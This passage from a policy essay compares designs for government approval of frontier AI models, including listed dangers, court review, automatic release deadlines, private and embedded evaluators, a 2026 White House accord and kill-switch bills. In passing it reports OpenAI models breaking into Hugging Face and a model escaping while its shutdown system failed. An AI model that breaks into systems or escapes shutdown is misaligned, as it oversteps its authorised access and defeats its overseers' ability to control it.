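Amodei would let the government block a release only for the four dangers in his June essay, which include cyberattack and biological weapons. An agency limited to this list would wrongly block fewer models, because most models pose none of these dangers. But developers would answer only to customers and courts for other harms, and the agency could not act on a new danger until someone added it to the list.

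The list would do less to prevent political misuse than it seems to. When the Commerce Department cut off Fable in June, defenders of the decision cited the danger of cyberattack, which any such list would include. An official with a grudge could cite the same danger. Congress could make this harder by requiring the agency to show that a model would give attackers much more help than products already on sale. Anthropic could then have used its finding that weaker models could spot the same vulnerabilities as a legal defence.

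A comparison with existing products needs a fixed starting point. If each new model may be 10% more dangerous than the most dangerous one on sale, the limit could more than double in eight releases. The FDA has a similar problem with medical devices that it clears because they resemble older ones. Congress could avoid this by requiring the agency to compare every new model with those on sale in a specified year. Large developers would still lobby over the threshold, but a short list of reasons for refusing approval would give them fewer grounds for asking the agency to stop a rival.

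### Published criteria and a fast court

If the agency publishes its criteria, developers know what evidence to submit and will probably run the tests they need earlier. If it must also give written reasons for its decisions, a judge can review those reasons.

Clear criteria and fast courts reduce officials' bargaining power most when combined. The developer in the earlier example had a model that would earn $2 billion over a year. If vague criteria gave it an even chance of winning a six-month lawsuit, it would grant favours worth up to $1.5 billion to avoid a fight with officials. Clear criteria that made it sure of winning would cut this to $1 billion, and a court that ruled in two weeks under vague criteria would cut it to about the same amount. Clear criteria and a two-week ruling together would cut it to about $77 million.

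American judges can move quickly. Judge Lin suspended the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic 22 days after it formally designated the company a supply chain risk, though her final ruling took another five months. In the parallel case, the appeals court in Washington deferred to the Pentagon. Courts therefore restrain political misuse, but less reliably when officials invoke national security. Congress could help by letting judges see classified test results and requiring officials to explain how they treated comparable models.

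Court review may also make an agency too lax. A developer will sue if officials refuse its model, but nobody has an equally strong reason to sue over an approval, since the future victims don't know who they are. Officials who can lose in court only by refusing will refuse less often. That might have helped correct the FDA's incentives in the 1970s, when Congress held hearings only about approvals. An AI agency would also need pressure against approving too readily. Congress could require published reasons for approvals and let state attorneys general challenge them. Published reasons would also make capture easier to detect, because rivals and journalists could see whether the agency had accepted evidence from one company that it rejected from another.

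### Release when the deadline passes

American merger law has an automatic deadline. Under the Hart–Scott–Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days. If officials haven't acted by then, the merger can go ahead. Officials can extend the wait by demanding more documents, which they do for about 2% of deals, but to stop a merger they generally have to persuade a judge.

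Chemical regulation shows how much the default matters. Under another 1976 law, a company could start making a new chemical 90 days after notifying the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), unless the agency acted. This was quick, but most notices contained no test data, so officials often had little evidence for judging safety. In 2016 Congress required the EPA to rule on each chemical's safety before production could begin. In the following years, the agency missed the 90-day deadline in most cases.

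Automatic release is therefore a proven way to speed up slow agencies, and it prevents officials from using silent delay as a threat. But it also leads to more wrongful approvals when officials run out of time. The EPA's sparse files are evidence of this, as are, less certainly, the disputed studies of drugs that the FDA approved close to its deadlines. An industry that wanted a weak review could also get one by persuading Congress to keep the agency understaffed.

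Developers and officials can both manipulate a review deadline. A developer could deliver its most worrying results in the last week, so the review period should start only when the file is complete. Officials could ask the developer to agree to a pause, as the EPA has often done, and a company that needs the agency's goodwill will usually agree. Congress could limit these pauses and require the agency to disclose them publicly.

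A court can break up a bad merger years later, but nobody can recall a model's weights once thousands of people have copied them. Automatic release therefore suits models that stay on the developer's own computers. Open-weight models with dangerous abilities should need the agency's explicit approval before release.

### A commission outside the president's control

Congress could give the power to approve to a commission whose members come from both parties, serve overlapping terms and can be removed only for misconduct or neglect. A president who wanted to punish one developer, or rush another's model through, would have to persuade several commissioners, some of them appointed by a predecessor. Members who disagreed could publish a dissent.

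This design now looks weaker, because legal protections for commissioners may not stop a president who is determined to remove them. In 2025 President Trump dismissed Democratic members of several commissions, including Christopher Hanson of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Supreme Court let him keep some of the others out of office while they challenged their dismissals.

A commission that is independent of the president can still be influenced by industry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, Stigler's example of an agency that kept new airlines out, was an independent commission. A commission would also have no obvious reason to be less strict with routine products than an ordinary agency, because its members would still get more blame for visible harm than for delay. Developers would not take more care just because five people made the decision instead of one.

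### Private evaluators with a government licence

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, have proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government decides what result it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Each developer must hire one of these regulators and follow its rules. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, while the government checks their results and withdraws the licences of those that fail.

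For driverless cars, the government might demand no more than one injury crash per million miles and leave the choice of tests to the private regulators. A regulator would lose its licence if the cars it supervised exceeded that rate. It could pay engineers more than a government office can, and it would lose customers if it worked too slowly. No single official could hold back a car to please the president, although the government could still threaten to revoke a regulator's licence.

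The idea works less well for catastrophes, because the government can't compare regulators by counting how many occur. It would have to judge a regulator's methods instead, which takes the expertise it had hoped to get from the regulators. Those methods are also immature. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the ways of evaluating them.

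A more familiar danger is that developers will choose the most lenient regulator. Suppose a private regulator has four clients, each of which will pay it $100 million over the next five years, and one threatens to leave unless its model passes. If the regulator refuses, it keeps $300 million of business. If it gives in, it keeps all $400 million unless the government finds out and takes away its licence. It can expect to earn more by giving in if the chance of discovery is below 25%. That chance is probably much lower for a flaw that might cause a disaster once in a hundred releases.

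This has happened in finance. From 1975 American regulators gave official status to certain credit-rating agencies, and bond issuers chose and paid the agencies that rated their bonds. In 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to thousands of mortgage securities. It later downgraded 83% of them, according to the commission Congress set up to investigate the 2008 financial crisis. The collapse in house prices explains many of the downgrades, but the commission also blamed the agencies' dependence on the banks that paid them.

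In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit. In an experiment, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and two colleagues worked with the state regulator to change the rules for a random group of plants. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) reports that these auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit. The plants then cut their pollution, apparently because they could no longer count on a favorable report.

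Rechecking would achieve less for AI than for pollution, because the chance that a model will help a terrorist is much harder to measure twice. Random assignment and central payment should still work, because they remove the reason to please the client. They would also remove much of the competition that Hadfield and Clark hoped would keep regulators quick and cheap, but I would accept that loss for frontier models.

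The 2025 framework for private governance, which warned that threatened industries might use a regulator against AI, would reward developers that chose to get certified by a licensed private body. They would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. This would encourage companies to take part, but it would also remove one of the few pressures on them to prevent harm to strangers. If the certifier were lenient, the public could be worse off than with no certification.

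### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator who sees only the finished model will miss what happens during training and internal use. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that developers give outside evaluators "employee-like access", and Anthropic has since begun working with some. Before August, OpenAI was not monitoring all its training runs. Evaluators with this kind of access could notice such a gap before a break-in reveals it.

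Outside evaluators could also pass internal warnings to people outside the company. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that The New York Times reported OpenAI ignored its staff's security concerns for months before its models broke into Hugging Face. An employee who overrules a worried colleague has less power over an evaluator who works for someone else.

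The arrangement can fail, as it did at Boeing. Some of the employees who acted for the FAA knew about the alarming simulator test of the 737 MAX, but Boeing paid them and no rule required them to report it. Outside evaluators would be more independent, but after sharing an office with engineers for months, they may come to see problems as the engineers do.

More than 100 researchers and others signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that tries to prevent this. Under its conditions, developers would not own or govern the evaluators' organisations or give them other significant business, and no payment would depend on the findings. The evaluators would control what they publish and disclose how much access they had. Each company would host several evaluator organisations, which could say where they disagreed with one another and with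 the company's staff. A lenient evaluator would then risk being contradicted by another.

In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) asks whether Anthropic's version will create meaningful oversight. It may not, because a company that invites evaluators in voluntarily can also ask them to leave. A statute could guarantee their access and require them to report serious dangers to the agency. The agency could then start its review months before release and finish it sooner. Congress should be careful about using government employees for this work, though, because officials working inside every frontier developer would learn a great deal that a vindictive president could use.

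### The same tests for the government's own systems

Congress could also require AI models used by government agencies to pass the same tests that the government imposes on companies. If the Pentagon could not deploy a new model until the model had cleared the same review as the public version, generals would complain about needless delay. Their complaints would carry more weight than a start-up's, so officials would have a stronger reason to keep reviews short. The requirement would also stop security agencies from freely using models that they had kept from everyone else. But officials impatient for a model might make the test easier for everybody.

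Nobody has tried this with AI, but the law on hazardous waste is similar. Since 1992 American states have been able to fine federal sites that break the rules, as they can fine companies. A president may exempt a site in the "paramount interest" of the country, for at most a year at a time, and must report the exemptions to Congress. In 1995 President Clinton used this power for a secret air base near Groom Lake, Nevada, where workers had sued over toxic smoke, exempting it from rules that would have forced it to disclose classified information. The case shows that the government can still keep such information secret, but a president had to sign the exemption and renew it every year.

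This design mainly restrains the government. It would not make developers more careful or free the agency from their influence.

### The White House accord and its auditors

The United States already has a weak version of private evaluation. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should have internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and a team that checks those controls. An outside auditor or evaluator should assess whether the controls work. A committee of independent directors should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

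The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. (SpaceX took part in place of xAI; Elon Musk runs both.) By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. It is to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

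The companies pick the auditors and will presumably pay them, since they agreed to "hire an external auditor" in the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The same arrangement failed in Gujarat and in the mortgage market. According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, the signatories did not agree on who is qualified to do the work, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could therefore examine controls it had helped design, or accept a narrow assignment that left out the main risks. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter standards, but the criticism is fair.

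A company that misses the deadlines faces no penalty. Duball reports that the White House announced no means of enforcement, and that President Trump called the accord "morally binding". A broken promise might still have legal consequences. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, tells companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these match what they are telling Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. If a company publicly makes a safety promise it never meant to keep, a prosecutor could plausibly treat that as deceiving customers.

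The auditors may find gaps like those in OpenAI's monitoring, which would be useful. But they will assess a company's controls, not whether a model is fit for release, and the developer can release the model whatever they find. The accord also offers companies no protection from political pressure. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, and one of his deputies there is Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon memo that called Anthropic a "hostile party". If the task force favours one signatory over another, a court has no criteria to apply.

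### Amodei's five principles

Amodei wants legislation to go much further than the accord. His November essay proposes five principles:

1. Developers must assess the risks of their models.
2. Outsiders must test the models and audit the developers.
3. Evaluators must work inside the companies.
4. Speed limits must prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement.
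5. Government and industry must pace the frontier as a whole.

The first three would give officials better evidence. The other two would extend the government's power from release to research. A developer might have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would cover models that a company uses only internally, but a delay in research does more harm than a delay at release.

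An underrated advantage of a fixed wait over a review is that no official has to decide whose model is safe. If every developer must wait 60 days after a large enough advance, companies have little to lobby for and politicians have little to sell. Officials would still have to decide what counts as a large enough advance. The wait would also hold up harmless models as long as dangerous ones, and it would achieve nothing if nobody used the time to run tests.

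### Bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced on 23 July 2026, relies mostly on requiring developers to provide information. Large developers would have to publish model cards, assess and manage catastrophic risks, report incidents and submit to independent audits. Smaller companies would have lighter duties. The summary in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes no power to block a release. The Obernolte–Trahan plan does include that power but leaves the final decision to a judge. This protects developers well against political misuse, though the plan's private verifiers could still be lenient.

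The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced the same day by Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, deals with models already running. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). This would be worth requiring even if the government had no power to use the switch, because OpenAI's own shutdown system failed when a model escaped in September.

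The bill would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, but only in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). One of these is a "loss-of-control scenario", defined as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend (Rozen, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, 2026). Read literally, that definition might cover an agent that deletes the wrong customer's files. Before passing the bill, Congress should tie the power closely to the threat to human life or the economy that the sponsors have in mind.

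A Senate draft comes closest to government approval. Its negotiators are Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Developers of the most advanced models would have a legal duty to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. In September the negotiators were still discussing how much power the government should have and had published no text, according to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

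They also disagreed about who should run the tests. Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts. So does Microsoft, which builds AI models and sells other companies' models. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, alongside reviews by qualified outsiders.

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, who proposed licensing in 2023, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. It would bar developers from deploying an advanced model without taking part in a Department of Energy testing programme, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day for violations. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the senators were urging congressional leaders in September 2026 to hold a vote on their AI legislation.

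None of these proposals is close to becoming law. House committees had approved 11 AI bills by 17 September, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Duball reports that President Trump still opposes federal legislation and that House Speaker Mike Johnson called consensus "elusive". Any bill that has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse with the current Congress, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a new Congress with many more Democrats. WilmerHale expects the new Congress to investigate AI companies more often, whether or not it passes a law.

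### The designs compared

The table shows how each design would change the blunt approval power described at the start of this section. "Helps" means the design would make a failure less likely or less serious, and "hurts" means the opposite. Private evaluators have two rows because their effect depends heavily on who chooses them.

Entries marked with an asterisk rest at least partly on evidence. Some of that evidence comes from American AI policy in 2026, but most comes from other industries, such as airlines, finance and chemicals, and may not apply to AI. The other entries rest on the reasoning above about who gains and who gets blamed.

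| Design | Too little private care | Over-strict agency | Over-lax agency | Capture | Political misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power limited to listed dangers | Hurts (unlisted harms) | Helps | Hurts (new dangers) | Helps a little | Helps a little* |
| Published criteria, reasons and court review | Helps a little | Helps | Hurts, unless others can challenge approvals | Helps | Helps* |
| Automatic release after a deadline | Little change | Helps* | Hurts* | Hurts a little | Helps |
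| Independent commission | Little change | Little change | Helps a little | Little change* | Helps a little* |
| Licensed evaluators chosen by developers | Little change | Helps | Hurts* | Hurts* | Helps |
| Licensed evaluators assigned at random | Helps* | Little change | Helps* | Helps* | Helps |
| Evaluators inside companies | Helps | Helps a little | Helps | Mixed* | Little change |
| Same tests for government systems | Little change | Helps | Hurts a little | Little change | Helps |
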